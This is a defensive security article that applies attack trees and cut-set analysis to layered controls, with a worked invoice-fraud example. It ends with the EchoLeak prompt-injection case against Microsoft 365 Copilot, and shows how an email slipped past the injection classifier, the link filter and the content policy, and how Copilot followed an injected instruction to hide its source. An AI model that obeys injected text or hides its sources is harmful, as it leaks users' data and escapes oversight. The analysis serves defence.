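# Attack-tree analysis of layered controls: what still stops an attack when one control is bypassed

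## Attack trees, controls and layered defence

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could carry out an attack. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that would achieve it below, then the steps that would achieve those, and so on down to actions simple enough to judge one at a time. Security engineers draw attack trees to find where a system is vulnerable. They can also add the system's defences to the tree, assume that one has failed, and check which of the others could still stop the attack.

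That exercise suits software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and e-mail assistants. Companies usually protect such a model with several defences, and often at least one of these is also a trained model, which will get some cases wrong. Designers should therefore expect a single defence to fail sometimes, and the system's security depends on whether the others still stop the attack.

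### How to open a safe

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explains the idea with a safe. Slightly shortened, his tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Threaten the owner
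      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

The goal at the top is the root, and the entries with nothing beneath them are the leaves. Under an OR, the attacker needs only one entry, so a burglar who can cut the safe open does not need the combination. Under an AND, the attacker needs every entry.

To eavesdrop successfully, the attacker must listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination. Doing both gets the attacker the combination from the owner, which opens the safe. These two leaves together form an attack path, meaning a set of steps that is enough to reach the root. Listening alone is not enough, so it is not an attack path. Bribing the owner is another attack path, with a single step.

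In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the safe opens if

pick ∨ cut ∨ bad installation ∨ written note ∨ bribe ∨ threat ∨ (listen ∧ owner speaks)

*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) uses a formula of this kind, called a "structure function", to check whether a given set of steps reaches the root. It also notes that specialists still disagree about whether a leaf is an action or a smaller goal. Treating leaves as actions is more useful for work on defences, since a lock or a filter acts on something the attacker does.

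Once the tree exists, the analyst can attach values to the leaves and work upwards. Schneier first marks each leaf possible or impossible. An OR is possible if any entry under it is possible, an AND only if all of them are. In his illustration two attacks survive, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Then he tries costs: an OR takes the cost of its cheapest entry, an AND the sum of its entries. Suppose the burglar has no special equipment. The cheapest attack is now a bribe of $20,000. Schneier next imagines paying the person who knows the combination more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cost of the whole attack goes up, but only to $60,000, because at that price it is cheaper to hire thugs and make threats. The defender has made one step four times as expensive and the attacker has moved to a different path. (All the figures are invented, as Schneier says himself.)

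An attack tree contains only the attacks that someone thought of. Schneier recommends giving the tree to another person and repeating the process, possibly for months. In *Threat Modeling*, a textbook for software designers, Shostack (2014) suggests marking attacks that a defence already prevents and leaving them in the tree, so that later readers can see that someone considered them. He also suggests testing the assumption that a marked attack is impossible. Many of these attacks are impossible only if a lock or filter works as expected.

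### From missile silos to museum doors

Safety engineers had been drawing trees of this kind since the early 1960s. They called them fault trees, and put an accident at the root where a security analyst would put an attacker's goal. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, credits the idea to a Bell Telephone Laboratories report of September 1962 on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The accident was an unintended launch, and Boeing's sample tree gives it three branches: a fault starts the proper launch sequence, random failures produce the launch events without any sequence, or a fault enters the sequence partway through after random failures have done the earlier steps.

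The method spread to nuclear power, where *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) turned a training course for the US nuclear regulator into a standard text. NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 because an early calculation for the Apollo programme had given such a low chance of success, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). That handbook describes a practice that is important here, in which engineers set a component to "failed" in the tree and then look for actions that would limit the consequences. It also shows how to find minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the accident.

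Security researchers borrowed the diagram in the 1990s. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2014), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace this to Weiss, who in 1991 drew a "threat logic tree" for gaining administrator rights on a UNIX computer. Amoroso followed in 1994, and Salter and colleagues first used the name "attack tree" in 1998, a year before Schneier's article made it popular. Mauw and Oostdijk, who gave the trees a formal mathematical meaning in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), remark that people usually credit Schneier and overlook the older work on fault trees.

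Boeing told the contractors in its ground rules to assume that failures happen at random. That assumption did not carry over to the analysis of attacks, because an attacker chooses a path. If two of three paths into a building are nearly hopeless and the third is easy, a sensible burglar will take the third, so an average over the three does not describe any actual burglary. Analysts therefore examine each path separately.

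In Schneier's trees, defences appear only in the values, as a leaf that becomes impossible or more expensive. Attack-defence trees give defences their own nodes. *Beyond 2014*, a survey of the field by Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), explains that a goal of one side can be countered by a goal of the other, so the defender can respond to a step of the attack and the attacker can respond in turn. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia et al., 2024) illustrates this with the theft of the Mona Lisa. The thief can enter the Louvre by the door or by a window. The museum puts an alarm on the door, and the thief responds by disabling it, which takes a username AND a password. The alarm therefore has a small attack tree of its own beneath it, and the door's security depends on how hard that attack is to carry out.

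In later formal work, such as *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), the attacker and defender each choose which of their basic steps to activate, and a string of zeros and ones records each side's choices. An analyst can then hold the attack fixed, change the defences and compare the results.

### What a control does

A control is anything that prevents, detects or limits a step in an attack. The museum's alarm is a control, and so is a permission on a computer file.

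Many controls around language models exist because of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the system, because the model reads the hidden instructions while carrying out the user's own request, such as summarising an inbox.

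In *How Microsoft Defends Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Microsoft (2025) sorts its controls by function, and these categories apply to buildings as well as software.

Some controls prevent a step in an attack, as a locked door does. An AI assistant's designers can give the model standing instructions to ignore commands found in documents, or mark all outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words. Microsoft calls its marking technique Spotlighting.

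Other controls detect a step in an attack. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a model trained on known injection techniques, flags incoming text that resembles them. Detection alone does not stop an attack. As Microsoft notes, the application must then block the text or take some other defensive action. An alert that a security team reads the next morning comes too late to stop an attack that takes two seconds.

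Another group of controls limits the damage the model can do if an injection succeeds. Designers can restrict which files the assistant may open, or block known routes by which data could leave. Microsoft says it does not rely on blocking every injection, and compares this approach to the protections in ordinary software that keep a programming error from becoming a break-in.

The last group of controls requires a person to act. In Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program, the Copilot assistant can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft uses this kind of approval where it can't detect or limit the harm well enough, and acknowledges that it is less convenient. A less obvious drawback is that the control works only if the person can see from the screen that something is wrong and is still paying attention after fifty requests.

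Whether a control prevents a step in an attack or limits the damage depends partly on the root of the tree. For example, a rule that stops data from leaving the company limits the damage if the root is "make the assistant follow the attacker's instructions", but prevents a step if the root is "steal the data". Choosing the root before classifying the controls avoids confusion.

### Classifiers and fixed rules

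Controls also differ in how they produce a result. A classifier, such as Prompt Shields, is a trained model that labels an input or output as allowed or not, with some rate of error. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule and gives the same result each time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives examples such as permissions that grant a tool only what its task needs, a list of approved network destinations, and a cap on transaction size.

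The difference between a classifier and an allowlist matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose that a classifier misses one malicious message in a hundred and that each try is independent. After a hundred tries, the chance that at least one message has got through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attackers may do better, since they learn from what the classifier blocks. A correctly enforced allowlist blocks every request to an address that is not on it, however many times the attacker tries.

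For that reason, Microsoft and the 2026 survey both argue for using a fixed rule wherever one will do. But a fixed rule covers only the step it was written for. Microsoft describes how an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a way to leak data through images in an assistant's output. The company blocked that route with a deterministic control, then looked for similar routes, such as untrusted links. The control guaranteed protection against the image route, but only after Rehberger had found it. Any gap in a fixed rule is also there every time, so an attacker who finds it once can keep using it.

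Some security tasks also have no known fixed rule. Microsoft describes the deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research problem, because the same sentence can be a harmless quotation in one e-mail and a command in another. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed restrictions with a language model's judgement, because fixed restrictions ignore context and can make an assistant useless, while the model's judgement is open to the manipulation it is supposed to catch.

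The 2026 survey counts human approval among the deterministic controls. The rule that a person must approve an action is deterministic, but the person's answer can vary. It seems better to treat the two separately in an attack tree, because an attacker can either find an action that the system allows without approval or get a tired user to click "yes".

### A list of layers is not a path

Defence in depth means using several controls so that if one fails, others may still stop the attack. Nearly everyone who writes about securing language-model systems recommends it, because no single control is good enough. The 2026 survey describes the limits of several controls. Filters miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. Showing the model's sources helps the reader check an answer, but a malicious source can still shape it. Training the model to behave well lowers the risk but does not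 guarantee safety. On this last point, *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents (assistants that act through software tools), observes that as models get better at following instructions, they also become more susceptible to injected ones.

The advice is sound as far as it goes, but people usually write it down as a list of controls. Such a list helps a team notice that it has no controls of a certain type, but it doesn't show which controls a particular attack would meet. Microsoft groups controls by purpose, into prevention, detection and limiting the impact. *AgentSys* groups them by location, into measures inside the model, filters on its input, and restrictions in the system around it. Google Cloud groups them by mechanism, with fixed policies as one layer and defences based on a model's reasoning as the other.

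*Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) includes a tree whose root is an attack on a server. The attack can happen in three ways: an insider attacks the server, an outsider attacks it, or someone steals it. A properly configured firewall, which filters network traffic, can prevent the outsider's attack but not the theft. A second firewall would add another layer of defence without making the server any harder to steal.

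The same thing happens with an assistant. A company might install three controls: a classifier that screens incoming e-mail for injected instructions, a list of approved web addresses to which the assistant may connect, and a rule that a person must approve every payment. An attacker wants the assistant to send colleagues a fraudulent link from the user's own account, one of the harms that Microsoft describes. The address list does not block the message, because it travels through the company's own mail system. The payment rule does not apply, because the attack involves no payment. Only the classifier can stop this attack, and it is also the control most likely to make a mistake.

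In 1999, Schneier wrote about people who doubled the length of their encryption keys while leaving their keyboards open to spying software. He compared them to a defender who plants one enormous stake in the ground and hopes the enemy will run into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that layered controls are worthwhile because they observe different points in the path of an attack. A list of controls doesn't show whether they do, but an analyst can check this for a given system by drawing the paths. The evidence for the general advice is thinner than its popularity suggests. The same work notes that Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, did not measure the layered defences it recommends. Two controls on the same path may also share a weakness and fail together, so even a correct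 count of controls can overstate the system's protection.

The analysis therefore takes one attack path and one control at a time and examines what else stops the attack if that control is bypassed.

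## How to model a bypassed control and find what still blocks the attack

Suppose that a fraudster wants a company to pay a false invoice. The company is imaginary, but its controls are common ones. A document classifier, C1, screens incoming invoices for signs of forgery. A clerk then telephones the supplier to confirm the bank details; this call-back check is C2. After that, the invoice goes into one of two queues. The ordinary queue has an approver, C3, who must release each payment. The urgent queue skips the approver but requires a second signature, C4. The tree looks like this:

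- Get the company to pay the false invoice (AND)
  - Get it past the classifier, C1
  - Get it past the call-back check, C2
  - Get the payment released (OR)
    - Use the ordinary queue and get past the approver, C3
    - Use the urgent queue and get past the second signature, C4

Each entry that names a control is a guarded step, meaning something the attacker attempts with a control in the way. A guarded step succeeds if

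attempt ∧ (control absent ∨ bypass)

The attack gets past the classifier stage if the fraudster submits the invoice and either the company has no classifier or the invoice gets past it. The formula includes the attempt because a weakness in the classifier causes the company no loss until someone sends a false invoice through it.

The bypass is a node in the tree, so it can have a small tree of causes beneath it. The analyst can also leave it as a leaf and assume that it has happened without knowing how. This is especially useful for classifiers, because nobody can list every false invoice that a classifier would accept. The analyst can still examine what happens after it accepts one.

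Assuming that a control is bypassed ignores how hard the bypass is, so the analysis covers only what still blocks the attack afterwards. Finding out how often the control fails takes testing.

### Attacking a defence

Attack-defence trees can express the same thing with a defence node and an attacker's response to it. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues defined these trees to allow defences at any level, so a control can guard a whole branch or a single action. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* combines a step x with its countermeasure y as x ∧ ¬y ("x and not y"). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the outsider's attack on the server becomes 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0 once the firewall is in place.

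Now give the attacker an answer to the defence. Write a for the attempt, d for the defence and b for the action that defeats it. The defence works if it is in place and the attacker has not defeated it, which is d ∧ ¬b. The attack step therefore succeeds if

a ∧ ¬(d ∧ ¬b)

The part after the first ∧ is true if the defence is missing or if the attacker has defeated it, so the whole expression equals

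a ∧ (¬d ∨ b)

This is the guarded-step formula in symbols. Analysts who already have software for attack-defence trees can use it to model bypasses without new notation.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* builds the rule from an inhibition gate, whose output is true if its inhibited input is true and its trigger input is false. Either the attacker or the defender can own a gate, so an attacker's action can inhibit a defence that would otherwise inhibit an attack. In the paper's example, an attacker who wants a user's data needs both the user's credentials and a decryption key. The attacker can get the credentials through blackmail, phishing, a software flaw or a weakness in access control. Training the user prevents phishing, and regular software updates prevent attacks through the flaw and the weakness. But the attacker can stop the updates by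 hijacking DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

The hijack reopens two ways to the credentials, but an analyst who lists only steps towards the data could easily leave it out because it doesn't steal anything. The attacker would still need the key, which has its own defence. But an attacker willing to blackmail the user can ignore the updates, since nothing in the tree counters blackmail.

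A numerical example in the same paper shows why an attacker might choose to defeat a control. One attack costs 10 and an alternative costs 20. Two defences, which work only as a pair, block the cheaper attack, but the attacker can defeat them for 5. That attack now costs 15, which is still less than 20, so a rational attacker defeats the defences instead of switching to the alternative. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the defences before choosing an attack. This assumption is pessimistic for a stranger with one chance, but about right for someone who can send invoices every week and see which ones the company pays.

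### How controls fail

The causes beneath a bypass node depend on the control, but a few of them come up again and again.

A control can miss an attack, as when the classifier labels a false invoice as genuine or the clerk believes a convincing voice on the telephone. A fixed rule can miss one too. If the company requires a second signature above a certain amount, an attacker can avoid it by splitting the sum across two invoices below that amount.

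An attack path can also go around the control. For example, an employee might receive an invoice by post and type the details into the payment system. The invoice never passes through the classifier, so the classifier has made no error. This path is clearest as a separate branch, joined by an OR, with only the controls that the posted invoice would meet. An analyst who instead adds "sent by post" as a cause under C1 may overlook that posted invoices also skip the call-back check.

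Someone can also switch the control off, such as an administrator doing maintenance, a manager tired of seeing genuine invoices blocked, or the attacker. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) discusses an airbag that fires only after a component called a voter has compared several signals, such as those from a crash sensor and a gyroscope. The voter prevents one faulty signal from setting off the airbag. An attacker who tampers with the voter can set off the airbag when there is no crash, so the attack tree needs to include attacks on the protective component itself.

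Overload is harder to classify because whether it counts as a bypass depends on the attacker's goal at the root of the tree. Designers must choose whether a control that receives more invoices than it can check lets the excess through (fails open) or holds it back (fails closed). Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that a time or length limit does not solve this problem for guardrails built on language models, because failing open lets unsafe actions through and failing closed denies service to legitimate users. If the fraudster wants the company to pay a false invoice, only failing open helps. If a rival wants to stop the company from paying anyone, a control that fails closed can be the means of attack.

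Finally, a control can raise an alarm that nobody acts on. For example, the classifier marks the invoice as suspicious, but the warning goes to a mailbox that no one reads, and the company pays the invoice.

Safety engineers use a standard method, failure modes and effects analysis, to look for causes like these. They go through a system function by function and ask what happens if the function stops, gives a wrong result, acts when it shouldn't or works only in part. A security control that wrongly blocks genuine invoices can also weaken security, because if it happens often enough, staff are likely to ask for an exemption that gives attackers a way around the control.

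The engineers also score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to set priorities. Nigam and colleagues caution that the occurrence score means little to a security engineer because it describes faults, not attacks. A classifier might make a certain error once a year on ordinary invoices, but an attacker who has discovered the error can trigger it every day.

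### An alarm needs a response

Attack countermeasure trees give detection and response separate nodes, so they can represent an alarm that is ignored. Roy (2010) developed them in *Attack Countermeasure Trees*, a master's thesis at Duke University, to improve on earlier "defence trees", which allowed defences only at the leaves. Attack countermeasure trees allow defences at any level. They contain attack events, detection events and mitigation events, which are actions that stop the attack or reduce its effects. Roy, Kim and Trivedi published the method as a journal article in 2012.

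A countermeasure in such a tree works only if detection and mitigation both succeed. The guarded step therefore succeeds if

attempt ∧ (¬detection ∨ ¬mitigation)

If mitigation is 0, the bracket is true whatever the value of detection, so the attack step succeeds however accurate the alarm is. If the company's classifier only flags invoices, C1 can be bypassed either because the classifier misses the forgery or because it flags the forgery and nobody holds the payment. A better classifier helps only in the first case.

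*Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga, 2015) adds time to the analysis. In its model, the response starts only after detection has finished. Each takes a random time with its own average, so the average total time is the sum of the two. If a company needs one minute on average to notice a false invoice and four hours to stop the payment, noticing it in one second would save only 59 seconds, while halving the response time would save two hours.

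The model was applied to an attack by a malicious insider, an example from Roy, Kim and Trivedi. When the response was assumed never to fail, adding detection lowered the attacker's chance of success. Allowing the response to fail raised that chance again, as expected. A security calculation that includes an alarm but leaves out the person or program that responds can therefore underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

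In their calculations, an attacker is also certain to succeed given enough time, because they assume that the time to complete an attack step follows an exponential distribution. The probability of success by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate, and this approaches 1 as t grows. This assumption fits repeated tries against a classifier, but not against a correctly enforced allowlist.

Other versions add more kinds of node. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes one by Wang and Liu with nodes for deception as well as detection and mitigation. The separation of alarm from response matters most for finding what still blocks an attack, because it affects how many controls an analyst can legitimately count.

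### From the tree to a list of remaining controls

A reader can see the paths in a tree as small as the invoice example. Larger trees are usually analyzed by finding their minimal cut sets, as safety engineers do with fault trees, but with bypasses in place of component failures. A minimal cut set is a group of bypasses that together let the attack succeed, and the attack fails if any one of them is removed. The sets can differ in size.

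Nigam and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fault tree in which any of four combinations causes an accident: {A, D}, {B, C}, {A} or {E, F}. Since A alone is enough, the engineer drops {A, D} and keeps the other three.

Security papers usually form such sets from the attacker's actions and call them minimal attacks. *How hard can it be?* (2024) does this for Wocao, a campaign catalogued by the research organisation MITRE. To get into the victim's network, the attackers could exploit one flaw in a server program, exploit another flaw, or obtain valid credentials and connect through the company's private network. That makes three minimal attacks, two with one step and one with two. The paper treats minimal attacks with few steps as the main threats, and notes that a system with many minimal attacks may be especially vulnerable.

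Assuming that the attacker attempts every step and that every control is in place gives sets of controls instead. The guarded-step formula then becomes 1 ∧ (0 ∨ bypass), which simplifies to bypass. A step with no control becomes 1 and drops out. This simplification is cautious because it assumes that unguarded steps always succeed, although in reality the fraudster may have trouble producing a plausible invoice.

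It also removes every "not" from the formula, so defeating an additional control can never turn a successful attack into a failed one. Engineers call this property coherence. The minimal sets are enough because every other successful combination is a minimal set with something unnecessary added.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Start each leaf with a family containing one set, which contains only that leaf.
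2. At an OR, put the families of all the entries together.
3. At an AND, take one set from each entry and merge them. Do this for every possible combination.
4. At the root, drop any set that contains another set in the family.
5. Choose a control, assume that the attacker has bypassed it, and delete it from every set.
6. Drop any set that now contains another.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that the rules for leaves, ORs and ANDs find every minimal set. If each leaf appears only once in the tree, the rules produce only minimal sets, so step 4 has nothing to drop. If a leaf appears in several places, the rules can also produce sets with unnecessary members.

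For the invoice, start at the bottom. The two queues give {C3} and {C4}, and the OR above them puts these into one family. The root is an AND, so merge {C1} and {C2} with each member of that family:

{C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C2, C4}

No set contains another. Both have three members, so the fraudster must get past three controls on either path, and no control is a single point of failure. (A single point of failure would appear as a set with one member.)

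If the fraudster has bypassed C1, it drops out of both sets, leaving {C2, C3} and {C2, C4}. The call-back check is on both paths, while the approver and the second signature are on one each. If the company doubts its classifier and can afford to improve only one other control, it should start with the call-back check, because the fraudster could avoid a stricter approver by marking the invoice "urgent".

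| Controls the fraudster has bypassed | Minimal sets that remain | What would still stop every path |
|---|---|---|
| None | {C1, C2, C3}, {C1, C2, C4} | C1, or C2, or C3 and C4 together |
| C1 | {C2, C3}, {C2, C4} | C2, or C3 and C4 together |
| C3 | {C1, C2} | C1 or C2 |
| C1 and C2 | {C3}, {C4} | C3 and C4 together |

The row for C3 shows why the last step of the procedure is necessary. Deleting C3 gives {C1, C2} and {C1, C2, C4}, and the longer set is removed because it contains the shorter one. The second signature still works, but it no longer helps stop the attack because a fraudster who can get past the approver will use the ordinary queue.

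The right-hand column follows from the sets. To stop the attack, the company needs at least one control to hold in each remaining set. In the row for C1, C2 belongs to both sets, so it is enough alone. C3 belongs to only one, so C4 must also hold to cover the other. If a deletion leaves an empty set, nothing on that path blocks the attack.

The sets show how many controls remain on each path, but not how strong they are. Two careful people may be harder to get past than three careless ones, so a path with two controls is not necessarily easier to attack than a path with three. The sets reliably show which paths have no controls left and which have only one, and they identify that control.

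### One forgery, two controls

Suppose the clerk makes the call-back using the telephone number on the invoice. The fraudster can print an accomplice's number there, and the accomplice will confirm the bank details. A forgery good enough to get past the classifier then defeats the call-back check as well.

Call this forgery F. It is a common cause, a single event that defeats two controls. In the tree, it belongs under both bypass nodes. Let C1 and C2 now stand for a bypass by any other means, and the condition for a successful attack becomes

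(C1 ∨ F) ∧ (C2 ∨ F) ∧ (C3 ∨ C4)

Merging the families of the two left-hand brackets gives {C1, C2}, {C1, F}, {F, C2} and {F}. Two of these contain {F} with something unnecessary added, so {F} and {C1, C2} remain. With the payment queues included, there are four minimal sets:

{F, C3}, {F, C4}, {C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C2, C4}

The smallest sets now have two members instead of three. The company has not removed any controls, and its procedures manual still lists three controls on each path. But a fraudster with a good forgery has only one person left to defeat.

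This also means that the result of assuming C1 is bypassed depends on how the bypass happened. If the fraudster used F, deleting F from the sets leaves {C3} and {C4}, and the call-back check is already bypassed. If the classifier missed the invoice for an unrelated reason, deleting C1 leaves sets that still have two members, so the fraudster has more to do. It is safer to run the deletion once for each cause beneath the bypass node. An analyst who deletes only C1 will conclude that C2 remains, which is wrong if the fraudster used F, the case that matters most.

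The company can easily fix this by having the clerk take the telephone number from its existing supplier records. F then defeats only C1, and every set has three members again. A better classifier would help by making F less likely, but the smallest sets would still have two members.

The procedure can calculate the consequences of a shared cause such as F only after someone has drawn it in the tree. To find F, someone has to ask where the telephone number comes from. A sensible routine is to take each minimal set and check whether any two of its controls depend on the same document, person, administrator's account or underlying model. For example, if the clerk who makes the call is also the approver in the ordinary queue, bribing that employee defeats both C2 and C3.

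### Repeated leaves and large trees

F appears in two places in the tree, so calculating values from the leaves upwards can give the wrong result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show the problem with a tree of three leaves, in which the attacker needs a or b, and also b or c. The costs are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. The cheapest way to satisfy each half is b, so the calculation adds 2 and 2 at the AND to get 4. But the attacker has to do b only once, so the attack costs 2.

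Probabilities go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the forgery works one time in ten and is the only way considered for getting past C1 and C2. A bottom-up calculation gives each bypass a probability of 0.1 and multiplies them, for a 1 per cent chance that the invoice gets past both controls. The true figure is ten times higher, at 10 per cent, because the second control fails whenever the first one does.

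The calculation fails because each node uses only what lies beneath it. At C2, it therefore cannot account for the same forgery having already counted against C1. Minimal sets avoid this error because a set contains each member only once. The three-leaf tree has the minimal sets {b} and {a, c}, which cost 2 and 7, so the correct minimum cost is 2.

The probabilities of the sets can't simply be added to get an overall probability, because more than one set can occur at the same time. If a, b and c are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1 for {b}, plus 0.01 for {a, c}, minus 0.001 for the case where all three happen, which gives 0.109. The bottom-up method gives each half of the tree a probability of 0.19 and multiplies the halves to get 0.036, about a third of the correct value.

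Even the correct sum relies on the leaves being independent, which the survey by Kordy and colleagues lists as a requirement for calculating probabilities this way. Drawing F as a shared leaf handles a dependence the analyst knows about, but not the dependence between two classifiers that tend to miss the same invoices for reasons nobody has identified.

Repeated leaves do not distort the answers to some questions. Suppose the numbers in the three-leaf tree are levels of skill, so that an OR takes the lowest level among its entries and an AND takes the highest. Each half then requires level 2, and so does the whole attack, which is correct. Counting b twice does not change the result, because the higher of 2 and 2 is still 2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method gives the right answer for a class of questions with this property. Schneier's marks for "possible"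 and "impossible" belong to the same class. An analyst can therefore mark F as possible, work upwards through a tree full of repeated leaves, and trust the result on whether any path is open, but must take more care with costs and probabilities.

The other difficulty is the number of minimal sets, which doubles with each new stage that has two routes, each with its own control. The invoice has one choice of route and therefore two minimal sets. A second such stage makes four, and twenty make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, although the tree has only forty leaves.

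Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that when branches share leaves, finding even one successful attack of the smallest possible size is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every tree as trees get larger. They use binary decision diagrams, which often help. Each is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, one for each leaf, ending in "the attack succeeds" or "the attack fails". Where two parts of the flowchart would be identical, the software stores only one. The diagram can still become enormous in the worst case, and its size depends heavily on the order of the questions. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* reports using such diagrams to compare the costs of attack and defence in randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes.

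A decision diagram also makes it easy to model a bypass. The analyst puts the question "has the attacker bypassed C1?" at the top and follows the "yes" branch. Everything below that branch describes the system with C1 gone, so the analyst can read off the remaining paths without first listing every set in the original tree.

Many trees also have branches that share no leaves with the rest of the tree. The analyst can work on such a branch separately and treat it as a single leaf elsewhere. The two payment queues form such a branch, provided that the clerk and the approver are different people. If R stands for "get the payment released", the four minimal sets reduce to {F, R} and {C1, C2, R}. The analyst can leave the details of R, {C3} and {C4}, until someone needs to know which queue the fraudster would use.

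## EchoLeak: an e-mail attack that passed three controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's private data to an outsider. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

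Copilot answers a question by searching the user's e-mail, files and chats for relevant material, then passing what it finds to a language model along with the question. Anyone can send an employee an e-mail, so an outsider can add text to the material that Copilot searches. EchoLeak used this for an indirect prompt injection. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of how they got past three controls.

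Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the timeline from public documents. Microsoft did some repair work in April and deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Public disclosure followed on 11 June 2025. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). Both scores reflect an easy attack that requires no account and no action by the victim, but Microsoft's also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data, according to the public database entry in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

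Nobody has reported a real theft that used EchoLeak. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Victims would have had trouble noticing the attack, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that none occurred. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence, because the final version of the attack sent the data through a Microsoft service.

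### The attack as a tree

The attacker's goal was to get private data out of the victim's Copilot session. The data could travel inside a web address, because a server that receives a request can record the full address, including anything that someone has added to it. The tree looks like this:

- Send the victim's private data to the attacker's server (AND)
  - Get an e-mail with instructions past the injection classifier
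  - Have Copilot retrieve the e-mail when the victim asks a question
  - Have Copilot put private data into a web address in its answer
  - Cause a request to that address (OR)
    - Use a link (AND)
      - Get the link past the link filter
      - Have the victim click it
    - Use an image (AND)
      - Get the image past the link filter
      - Get the image request past the browser's content security policy

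Ravia describes no control on the second and third steps. The second step depended on luck, because the victim had to ask Copilot something that would bring up the e-mail. The researchers improved their chances by making one long e-mail look relevant to many common workplace questions. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim only has to use Copilot as usual.

With the cut-set method, the two ways of causing the request give two minimal sets:

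{classifier, link filter, click} and {classifier, link filter, content policy}

The first set includes the user's click because the attack needs it, but the click is a poor substitute for a control. Microsoft did not design it to stop attacks, and the user sees an ordinary link in an answer from a trusted assistant.

### What stood after each bypass

The researchers got past the first control, the injection classifier, by wording the e-mail as though its instructions were for the human recipient. Ravia attributes the miss partly to a shortage of good training data, since injections can be written in any language or tone and on any subject.

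This bypass alone gave the researchers no data. On both paths, they still had to get past the link filter. After that, one path required the user to click the link, and the other required a bypass of the content policy.

The link filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. But the text format Copilot uses has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter did not recognise all of them. The researchers had Copilot use a form the filter missed, which completed the attack, provided that the victim clicked the link.

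To avoid needing a click, they used images. A browser loads images as soon as it displays a page, so an image address can carry data out without a click. The link filter also covered images but had the same gap there. The only control left on this path was the content security policy, which here gave the browser a list of the places from which it could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

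At that stage, two controls had failed but the third still stopped the zero-click attack, which is the purpose of defence in depth.

The researchers then searched the permitted addresses for a service that would contact their server on the browser's behalf. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal websites, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address, so no control remained on the image path.

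The content policy never malfunctioned, since Teams was on its list. The gap was in what the permitted service could do.

Ravia counts a fourth safeguard, the references that show the user where Copilot's answer came from. The attacker's e-mail instructed Copilot not to mention the e-mail, and Copilot complied. This made the attack harder to discover, but the references do not belong in either minimal set, because a user would have seen a reference to the e-mail only after the image had loaded and the data had leaked.

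The three controls failed for unrelated reasons, so EchoLeak is not an example of a common-cause failure. Still, the researchers did not need all three to fail by chance at the same time, because they found a way past one control, reused it and then worked on the next.

### What Microsoft could have seen beforehand

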